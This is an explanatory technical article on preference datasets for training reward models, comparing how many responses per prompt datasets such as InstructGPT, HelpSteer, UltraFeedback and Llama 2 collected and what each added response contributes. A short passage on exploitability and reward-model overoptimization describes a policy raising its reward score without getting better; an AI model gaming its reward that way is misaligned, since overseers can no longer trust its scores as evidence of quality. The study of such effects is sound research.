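# How Many Responses per Prompt: The Shape of Preference Datasets and Its Effect on Reward Models

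## Background: preference data and the reward models trained on it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on preference data, which record a judge's preferences among two or more responses to the same prompt. They can then use the model in place of the judge to score millions of responses that nobody will read. The method suits tasks where quality is easy to recognize but hard to define. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can say which poem is better even though neither is the correct answer.

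People collecting preference data can spend a limited budget on more prompts or on more responses per prompt. These choices affect the reward model differently because training can extract only some information from a comparison.

### The pipeline

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard recipe took shape with InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the team sampled four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked the responses, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Third, the language model, called the policy in this step, answered prompts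 from a third set, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Language models now do much of the judging. The developer gives a model the prompt, two responses and instructions for comparing them, then records its verdict as if it were a person's. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for the simpler training methods come from AI judges. Lambert also notes that these judges have biases, such as GPT-4's preference for long answers and for text that resembles its own. Human verdicts are noisy too; InstructGPT's labelers, for example, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

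### From scores to probabilities

Since judges disagree, training needs a formula that turns scores into probabilities instead of a flat prediction of the winner. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

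where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The scores themselves usually come from a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, with $y_c$ as the chosen response and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual verdict:

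$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the judge picks the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If the judge does pick it, the loss is 0.31. If the judge picks the other, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the two scores is nearly three times as large. Over many comparisons of this pair, a difference of 1 is the best fit exactly when judges pick the first response 73% of the time. Disagreement among judges therefore adds noise, but it also provides information about the size of the gap.

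The formula assumes that a single number for each response can explain all the verdicts, so it cannot represent a group of judges who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, accordingly treats the Bradley–Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", and few practitioners would claim that it is more than that.

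A judge who sees more than two responses can rank them all. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a ranking of K responses. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The product describes a series of choices in which the judge picks the best of all K responses, then the best of the K − 1 that remain, and so on until one is left. When K = 2, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and applied the pairwise loss to those instead of using the full formula. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that both methods converge on the true scores for a simplified, linear reward model.

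### The constant that comparisons leave free

Only differences between scores enter these formulas. Add 10 to both scores in the example, so that they become 11.5 and 10.5, and the predicted probability is still 73%. In general one can replace $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is any number that depends on the prompt alone, and every comparison within a prompt keeps its probability:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

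Adding $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ also leaves the Plackett–Luce probability unchanged, because $e^{c(x)}$ multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction. The training loss is therefore the same for reward models that differ greatly in how they rank responses to different prompts. For example, a model could score the worst answer to a cooking question above the best answer to a legal question without increasing its loss. Collecting more comparisons between responses to the same prompt does not fix this, however many responses each prompt has.

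Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average. This sets the overall level of the scores but doesn't change the separate constants of individual prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of groups of reward models, adds a penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, because the minimum or median of several models' scores is meaningless if the models have settled on different constants. Ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, do not have this problem.

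Comparisons across prompts would also determine the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows them, and argues that they can even improve the quality of the labels, since responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. But they require the judge to make odd choices, such as whether a decent poem is better than a mediocre proof. The usual practice is still to compare responses to the same prompt.

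### What the scores are for

Whether the free constant does any harm depends on the use of the scores. In reinforcement learning the developer wants a policy that earns high scores without drifting far from the model it started as, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

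where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, or reference, and the sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero when the two give every response the same probability, and it grows large when the policy favors responses that the reference would almost never produce. Training then maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, with $\beta$ setting the price of drift. The policy that solves this problem has a known form: it multiplies each response's probability under the reference by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A constant added to every score for one prompt disappears in the rescaling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the point formally, so the ideal policy is the same whichever constants the reward model happens to have.

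Best-of-N sampling is simpler and requires no further training. The developer draws N responses to a prompt from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Since all N answer the same prompt, the constant again has no effect. This procedure also defines a new policy, whose drift from the reference model can be measured. Researchers long took its KL divergence to be exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest case, a model with two equally likely responses, the formula gives 0.64 for N = 4, but the true value is 0.46. The gap is small when N is modest and every individual response is unlikely, as one would expect with long texts. The paper also shows that the best of N beats a fresh draw from the reference model at most N/(N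 + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4.

The constant matters when developers compare scores across prompts. They often keep only the highest-scoring responses from a large pool as training data. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses to each, none of the five highest scores overall come from the fifth prompt. Adding 0.5 to all four of that prompt's scores would not change the training loss, but it would give the fifth prompt at least three of the top five places.

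*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the effect on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The paper first selected the top-scoring 30% of responses under each of six open reward models. It then subtracted from every score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, which changes no ranking within a prompt, and selected again. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the per-prompt constants in those models carried information about which prompts had good responses. Ratings fell even for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, although their loss did not require them to learn this information. Presumably it comes from the network's shared weights, and its presence is not guaranteed. A second experiment compared small reward models trained with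 and without a term for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term ordered pairs within a prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower.

A raw score thus means little by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that one has to judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects. Calibration is how closely the probabilities implied by the scores match how often judges actually choose each response, within a prompt or, where the data allow it, between prompts. Generalization is accuracy on prompts, responses or judges that were absent from training. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Exploitability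 is the extent to which a policy can raise its score without getting better, or while getting worse.

Experiments on exploitability need a stand-in for true quality, usually a score from a trusted model, which researchers call the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tracked the gold reward and the reward model's own score as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. The gold reward first rises, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then falls past some point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that this turning point must depend on the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data.

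### Direct preference optimization

Much of the evidence about preference datasets comes from experiments with no separate reward model in them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Their derivation starts from the ideal policy described above and solves for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

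$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response and hopeless to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is one more constant of the kind that cancels in a comparison. Put the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

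The policy's log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference, replace the scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, a predicted preference of 73% requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow about 22,000-fold. Because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens (the word fragments that make up the text), this growth is only about 10% per token when spread over a hundred tokens.

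DPO is popular in experiments that compare many datasets because it needs less computing power and less code than reinforcement learning, but its results do not necessarily apply to reward models. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) found that the reward implicit in a DPO policy fits the training data about as well as a separate reward model does but generalizes less well, especially when the test data differ in kind from the training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2025) looks for the cause of this weakness in how the two types of model compute their scores.

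A second difference is that ordinary DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses and scoring them. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, the rejected one by more, and that nobody quite knows where the lost probability goes. If a DPO run improves after a change to the dataset, the cause may be better information about preferences or better text for the policy to train on. The final policy's quality alone is not enough to tell which.

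### Breadth and depth

The breadth of a preference dataset is the number of different prompts in it. Its depth is the number of responses per prompt, or of comparisons among them. The number of comparisons alone reveals neither, since a full ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each of these four datasets has 36 comparisons:

| Prompts | Ranked responses per prompt | Responses in total | Comparisons |
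|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 36 |

The first dataset requires eight times as many responses as the last. It also contains 36 separate judgments, while the pairs in a ranking overlap, because a judge who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. A reward model trained on the single prompt would have no evidence about what makes a good response to any other prompt. Training on the 36 pairs would cover many prompts but only two responses to each, although best-of-N sampling may use the reward model to pick the best of sixteen.

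The two senses of depth can also differ. A developer may sample nine responses to a prompt, pay a judge to compare only two of them, and discard the rest. The dataset then has one comparison per prompt, even though the developer paid to generate nine responses.

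## How many responses per prompt well-known datasets collected

Developers of preference datasets who explain their choice of K usually do so in one sentence, and they tend to cite annotators' time and attention rather than statistics. The number alone can be ambiguous, because "four responses per prompt" may describe any of three procedures. A judge may rank all four responses, which orders all six pairs. A judge may instead score each response separately, so that a preference must be inferred from the difference between two scores. Or the developer may generate four responses but train on only one pair.

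### Picks, pairs and rankings

An early paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used four responses per prompt. The team trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers read a prompt and four outputs and picked the best. Early on, the team had found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores. They chose four outputs to spread the time a labeler spends understanding a prompt over several judgments. This should save the most time when the prompt is long, such as a news article.

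Picking the best of four responses shows that the winner beats the other three but leaves those three unordered, so the training loss used only the first factor of the Plackett–Luce formula, the one for the choice of the best response. About 5,000 picks were enough for the style tasks, while the summarization models used 60,000. The picks were noisy. On sentiment and Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries.

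In OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues collected comparisons between pairs of answers. They trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, mostly questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Contractors made about 21,500 comparisons, and the team released 19,578 of them. The team had collected many of these to test whether one version of the model was better than another, which naturally calls for pairs, and reused them as training data rather than waste them. The answers therefore came from an ad hoc mixture of model sizes and training methods.

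Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data also consists of pairs, which suit the task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a language model. At each turn they chose the more helpful of two replies and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, so the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the first batch came from roughly 11,000 conversations. Each turn is technically a new prompt, but it includes the conversation so far, so the prompts are less varied than the number of comparisons suggests.

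The crowdworkers' choices also affected which prompts came next. In a parallel set of conversations meant to provoke harmful replies, they picked the more harmful reply and continued from it. The team came to believe this had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue mainly from the better reply.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt "in order to speed up comparison collection". The rankings for the roughly 33,000 prompts contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but the team had to process all the pairs from a prompt together to avoid overfitting. Most of the responses came from models fine-tuned on the contractors' own answers, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

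Meta collected two responses per prompt for its Llama 2 models, mainly to maximize the diversity of the prompts, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, read one response from each of two variants of the model, picked the better one and rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-step scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way.

OpenAI had a ready supply of prompts from its customers, yet it collected many responses to each. Meta paid annotators to write prompts but collected only two responses to each. Neither choice is what the cost of prompts would suggest. Meta left other schemes to future work, so it preferred breadth based on judgment rather than experiments.

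### Scores for single responses

HelpSteer, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses ratings instead of comparisons. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) generated four responses to each of 10,459 prompts with a single 43-billion-parameter model. Annotators rated each response independently of the others for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team considered this more scalable than comparison because the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses per prompt, while the number of pairs grows with its square.

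That is true if somebody judges every pair separately, but ranking doesn't require that. A person can sort four responses with at most five comparisons, and nine with at most 19. HelpSteer's annotators had to supply five numbers for every response, or 20 per prompt. The saving over InstructGPT's method is therefore much smaller than the argument implies, if there is one at all.

Ratings put responses to different prompts on one scale, but they lose fine distinctions. For a later dataset, NVIDIA had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that many pairs received equal helpfulness ratings, and that annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those pairs.

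*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, collected one response from each of four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a reward model could not simply learn to associate one family's style with quality. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses in one request so that its standards would not shift between requests, which places the method between rating and comparison. The dataset has 340,025 pairs, about 11% fewer than the 383,802 possible with four responses per prompt, presumably because some scores were equal.

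GPT-4 also gave each response an overall grade in a separate request, which allows a rough test of whether scoring responses together matters. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the joint scores and another on the separate grades, adding the same older datasets to both. On three sets of human preferences, the two models' accuracy differed by no more than about a point. On WebGPT's comparisons, which neither had trained on, the model trained on joint scores was more accurate, at 65.2% against 62.0%. They suggest that seeing all four responses helped GPT-4 apply a single standard. They also note that the joint scores covered four specific aspects, while the separate grades covered only an overall impression. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

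In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA kept the ratings but halved the number of responses per prompt. They collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts "to minimize annotators' cognitive load", which they expected to improve the ratings. The same annotator now rated both responses one after the other, which made it easier to give a much better response a much higher score. The two responses always came from different sources. NVIDIA's own models wrote about 86% of the responses, and an outside model and human writers supplied the rest.

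The lengths of the texts make the team's reason plausible. In HelpSteer, the average prompt had 2,492 characters and the average response 497, so an annotator given four responses instead of two would have had only 29% more text to read. In HelpSteer2, the average prompt had 713 characters and the average response 1,493, so the increase would have been 81%. Ziegler and colleagues justified larger sets by noting that they spread the time spent reading the prompt over more responses, but that benefit is much smaller when the responses are longer than the prompt.

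A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. The same base model trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1%. But NVIDIA had changed the prompts, the models that generated the responses and the number of annotators as well as K, so the gain is weak evidence that a smaller K is better.

NVIDIA used human annotators partly for legal reasons. Wang and colleagues describe UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference datasets made with proprietary models such as GPT-4, as effective but hard to use commercially, because the providers' terms forbid using their models' output to develop competing models. A company that follows these terms has to pay people to judge responses, so each extra response costs more than it would with an AI judge.

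### Many responses, one training pair

Experiments on UltraFeedback often use only part of it. A popular "binarized" version, which suits DPO, has one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, so the loss uses only two of the four responses that GPT-4 scored. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), for example, trained on this version's roughly 64,000 pairs in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*.

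Tülu 3, a family of openly documented language models, uses the same approach on a larger scale. In the basic procedure, four models from a pool each responded to a prompt, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as in UltraFeedback. The developers labeled the response with the highest average as chosen and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. They also added prompts where one of the responses came from Tülu's own model. The final mixtures contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Based on its own tests, the team preferred adding new prompts to making more pairs from existing ones.

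The two discarded responses still affect the result, because the chosen response is the best of four rather than the better of two. But the reward model or policy is not trained on how the discarded responses compared with each other or with the remaining pair.

For 54,000 comparisons in Anthropic's data, the team used a system that sampled several replies, most often 16, and showed the crowdworker only the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. When both replies in a comparison came from this system, the crowdworker typically saw only 2 of 32 samples.

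### Repeat labels

A labeling budget can also pay for more opinions on a pair that has already been judged. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each to measure agreement. These queries still took up about a fifth of all the labels, because each received five labels instead of one.

Much of the annotation work in HelpSteer2 went into rating the same responses more than once. HelpSteer had one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 had at least three, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, for an average of 3.41. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best for each response. This left about 64,000 sets of ratings, compared with 37,000 in HelpSteer, even though HelpSteer2 has 42% fewer responses.

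Agreement on the helpfulness ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 in the final data. The rise is partly due to clearer guidelines and partly due to selection, since the team removed outlying ratings and then the responses whose ratings still differed widely. The final dataset excludes about half of the annotations.

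The comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* went through a similar filter. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better). The team averaged the three most similar scores and dropped any pair where those three spanned more than two points. For example, the team would drop a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three scores span four points. The team also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

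MultiPref has four human annotations for every pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that MultiPref has 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct responses, with 227 crowdworkers. The 10,461 figure is probably the number of pairs, because other researchers have sampled 10,000 pairs from the dataset. If so, the dataset has about two pairs per prompt and nearly 42,000 human judgments.

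Extra judgments make the labels more reliable. If each annotator independently picks the better of two responses 73% of the time, the majority of three annotators will pick it 82% of the time, at three times the cost. Repeat labels also show how much people disagree about a pair. Kaufmann and colleagues used the agreement among MultiPref's four annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was.

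### Newer collections

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. It has released a dataset, Arena 140k, with about 140,000 of these comparisons among 52 models, according to *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026). The 52 models form 1,326 possible pairs, so each pair has about 106 comparisons on average. The paper kept only the five models with the most data, which left 3,325 comparisons. It tried to learn from these which model people prefer for each category of prompt, and did little better than guessing.

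Community Alignment, from 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries. Its builders wanted to capture how values differ around the world. They argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the usual candidate responses are too alike for this, because people who disagree about a question cannot show it if every response takes the same view. The team therefore prompted models to produce candidates that differed from one another, and found that this helped training methods learn varied preferences. A larger K would not have helped if the extra responses had merely repeated the first few.

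Small research datasets can still include several responses per prompt. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses five responses to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The responses come from a deliberately varied group of models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, so each set is likely to vary in quality.

### The datasets side by side

The last column of the table gives the builders' reason for the number of responses or, failing that, the circumstances behind it.

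| Dataset | Size | Responses per prompt | Source of responses | Judge | Form of label | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 picks (style), 60,000 (summaries) | 4 | GPT-2 and policies trained from it | Hired labelers | Best of four | Spreads the cost of reading the prompt |
| WebGPT | 19,578 comparisons | 2 | GPT-3 models of several sizes | Contractors | Better, worse or equal | Many pairs began as evaluations |
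| InstructGPT | About 33,000 prompts | 4–9 | Mostly supervised models | Contractors | Ranking | Faster collection |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | About 162,000 comparisons | 2 per turn | Mostly 52-billion-parameter models | Crowdworkers | Choice | The choice continues the conversation |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons | 2 | Two variants of the model | Annotators | Choice with strength | More varied prompts |
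| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts | 4 | Four of 17 models | GPT-4 | Joint scores on four aspects | Varied responses, judged by one standard |
| HelpSteer | 10,459 prompts | 4 | One model | One annotator per response | Separate ratings | Work grows in proportion to K |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 2 | Two different sources | At least three annotators | Ratings, one after the other | Lower cognitive load |
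| Tülu 3 | 271,409 or 334,302 pairs | Usually 4, of which 2 kept | A pool of models and Tülu's own | GPT-4o | Scores turned into one pair | Adapted from UltraFeedback |
| MultiPref | 5,323 prompts | About two pairs | – | Four annotators per pair | Choice with strength | – |
| Arena 140k | About 140,000 comparisons | 2 | 52 models | Website visitors | Choice | Compares models two at a time |

The second column mixes prompts, pairs and picks because dataset builders report sizes in different units. Even a single dataset can have several reported sizes. *HelpSteer* lists 337,700 conversations for Anthropic's data, while *Llama 2* lists 166,353 comparisons. The first figure is about twice the second, presumably because it counts both responses in each pair. OpenAI's older summarization data has 176,625 comparisons in *Llama 2* but 92,858 pairs in *UltraFeedback*. HelpSteer's headline figure of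 37,120 "samples" counts responses. By that measure HelpSteer2 is much smaller, with 21,362, although it has 222 more prompts.

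## How much information each added response brings

In a full ranking of nine responses, the eight pairs of adjacent responses imply the other 28 pairs. The judge contributed more than eight comparisons, though, because the judge also had to work out which responses were adjacent.

### The bits in a ranking

Counting bits measures the information in a ranking better than counting pairwise comparisons. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. K responses can be ranked in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 orders, so if every order is equally likely beforehand and the judge makes no mistakes, a ranking carries $\log_2(K!)$ bits. That is 1 bit for two responses, 4.6 for four and 18.5 for nine. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, which could carry 6 and 36 bits if the comparisons were unrelated.

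Four responses have 24 possible orders. If A beats B, 12 orders remain, and if C beats D, six remain. Comparing the two winners, A and C, leaves three orders whichever wins, so it yields another full bit. Comparing B with C instead yields only 0.65 bits on average, because B ranks above C in just one of the six orders and the result is nearly predictable. If B does win, however, the whole order is settled, including A over D, which nobody compared. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that such inferences are possible and that the usefulness of a comparison depends heavily on which items it pairs.

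The information in partial rankings can be measured the same way. Picking the best of four responses, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers did, has four possible answers, so it gives 2 bits and settles three of the six pairs. Naming the worst as well gives 12 possible answers, or 3.6 bits, and settles five pairs, as *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) points out. Ranking the two middle responses, the sixth pair, would add 1 more bit.

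These figures are upper limits. If one response comes from a much stronger model and wins 90% of the time, even a perfect judge's verdict carries only 0.47 bits, because the result is easy to predict. Judging errors cause an even larger reduction. If either of two responses is equally likely to be better and the judge identifies the better one 73% of the time, the verdict carries 0.16 bits about which is better.

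The pairs in a ranking are not all statistically independent. If three responses are equally likely to come out in any order, the chance that A beats B is 1/2, but it rises to 2/3 if we know that A beat C. Under the Plackett–Luce model, pairs with no response in common are independent. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use this property to extract K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down, from each ranking of K responses, which makes two for K = 4 and four for K = 9. They doubt that human judges fit the model, because it implies that a judge shown several copies of A and several of B would decide each comparison between an A and a B independently, which they think is unlikely.

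### Reading once or reading again

Ranking looks much better when the cost is reading. Each row of this table describes a dataset with 36 pairs.

| Prompts | Ranked responses per prompt | Responses to read | Bits, at most | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 | 72 | 36.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 31.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 27.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

By this measure, each response in a set of nine provides four times as much information as each response in a pair, and counting the time spent reading prompts would widen the gap. But the last column assumes that the judge reads each response once and remembers it. Sorting nine responses can take 19 comparisons, each providing about one bit. A judge who had to reread both responses for every comparison would do 38 readings for 18.5 bits, or about 0.5 bits per reading, the same as with separate pairs. The advantage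 of ranking therefore depends on the judge's memory, and it should shrink as responses get longer.

*Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) tested a sorting algorithm that chose which medical images raters would compare next by the severity of their artifacts. It ordered 50 images with 206 comparisons for one rater and 211 for another, instead of all 1,225. A full ordering of 50 images contains $\log_2(50!) \approx 214$ bits, so each comparison yielded about one bit. Agreement between raters was slightly higher than with exhaustive comparison (0.77 against 0.71). However, the expert rater spent 3.17 seconds on each comparison in the sort and 1.23 seconds in the exhaustive set, presumably because a sort soon runs out of easy pairs. At those speeds, the sort takes about 11 minutes and the exhaustive set 25, so sorting reduced the number of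 comparisons by 83% but the time by only a little over half.

Text takes longer to evaluate than an image because it has to be read. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings among eight participants. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption, and a comparison requires about twice as much reading. Reading would take up an even larger share of the time for responses of several hundred words.

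### How many responses people can rank

The usual advice is to stop at about seven responses. It goes back to the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article on the "magical number seven", which proposed a limit on how much information people can process at once. Thomas Saaty and Mujgan Özdemir gave a mathematical argument for the same number in 2003, and Zhu and colleagues cite their argument when they restrict their own theory of rankings to small K.

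Özdemir (2017), in *Seven*, summarizes that argument, which concerns a decision method in which a person states, for every pair of items, how many times better one is than the other. These judgments can contradict each other, and the method includes a score for how inconsistent they are. For random judgments, the average score rises from 0.52 with three items to 1.35 with seven, but each further item adds less. Beyond seven, each item adds less than 0.10, which Saaty and Özdemir took as the smallest change that people can usefully respond to. They wanted some redundant judgments, because these improve validity, but not so many that the person could no longer locate the inconsistencies.

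That is weak support for limiting how many chatbot answers people rank. The 0.10 threshold is a convention, and the argument concerns numerical ratios, which are harder to give than an order. It also doesn't account for length, and nine one-line answers may well be easier to rank than four essays. InstructGPT's upper limit of nine exceeds the recommendation, but that alone does not make its rankings unreliable.

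Economists have more direct evidence from surveys in which consumers rank products. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, describe a pattern reported since 1982. When researchers fit a Plackett–Luce model to people's top choices alone and then include more and more of the ranking, the estimated preferences often get weaker. The common explanation is that people rank their favorites carefully and the rest more or less at random.

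Yan and Yoo show that the pattern can appear without carelessness. They consider hypothetical respondents who rank three options consistently, but whose preferences have a random part that follows a bell curve instead of the distribution that the Plackett–Luce model assumes. The model puts the best option 2.33 points above the worst when fitted to first choices, but only 1.97 points above it when fitted to complete rankings. The fit to complete rankings also predicts that people choose the worst option first 9.3% of the time, when the true figure is 6.7%. Tired annotators or a wrong assumption about the distribution could compress the scores of a reward model trained on full rankings in the same way. Fitting the top choices separately would reveal the compression but not which of the two caused it.

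Asking annotators for only the best and worst items spares them from ranking the middle ones, where the choices are likely to be hardest. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared this format, with four items at a time, to rating scales for the emotional tone of words and phrases. With equal numbers of annotations, the best–worst choices gave more repeatable scores. The paper notes that considering four items at once takes mental effort, but so does keeping each rating consistent with the others. The items were again short, which makes them easier to compare.

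### Comparisons as a cluster sample

The bit count measures how much a judge reveals about the order of the responses to one prompt, not how far that knowledge extends to other prompts. Survey statisticians face a similar difficulty when they interview several households in the same village. Each extra interview requires little travel, but neighbors resemble each other, so the tenth household adds less information than the first.

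Suppose a developer wants to know how often judges prefer the longer of two responses. For a request for a one-line summary, the shorter response may win every comparison, while for a detailed travel plan the longer one usually does. Comparisons on the same prompt therefore tend to agree. Let ρ be the correlation between two such outcomes on the same prompt, and $s^2$ the variance of a single outcome. The average of m outcomes from one prompt has the variance

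$$\frac{s^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, for which Yansaneh, in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, gives the same formula. With 20 households per cluster and ρ = 0.05, it equals 1.95, so the survey is only about as precise as a simple random sample half its size. Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that m comparisons are worth:

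$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

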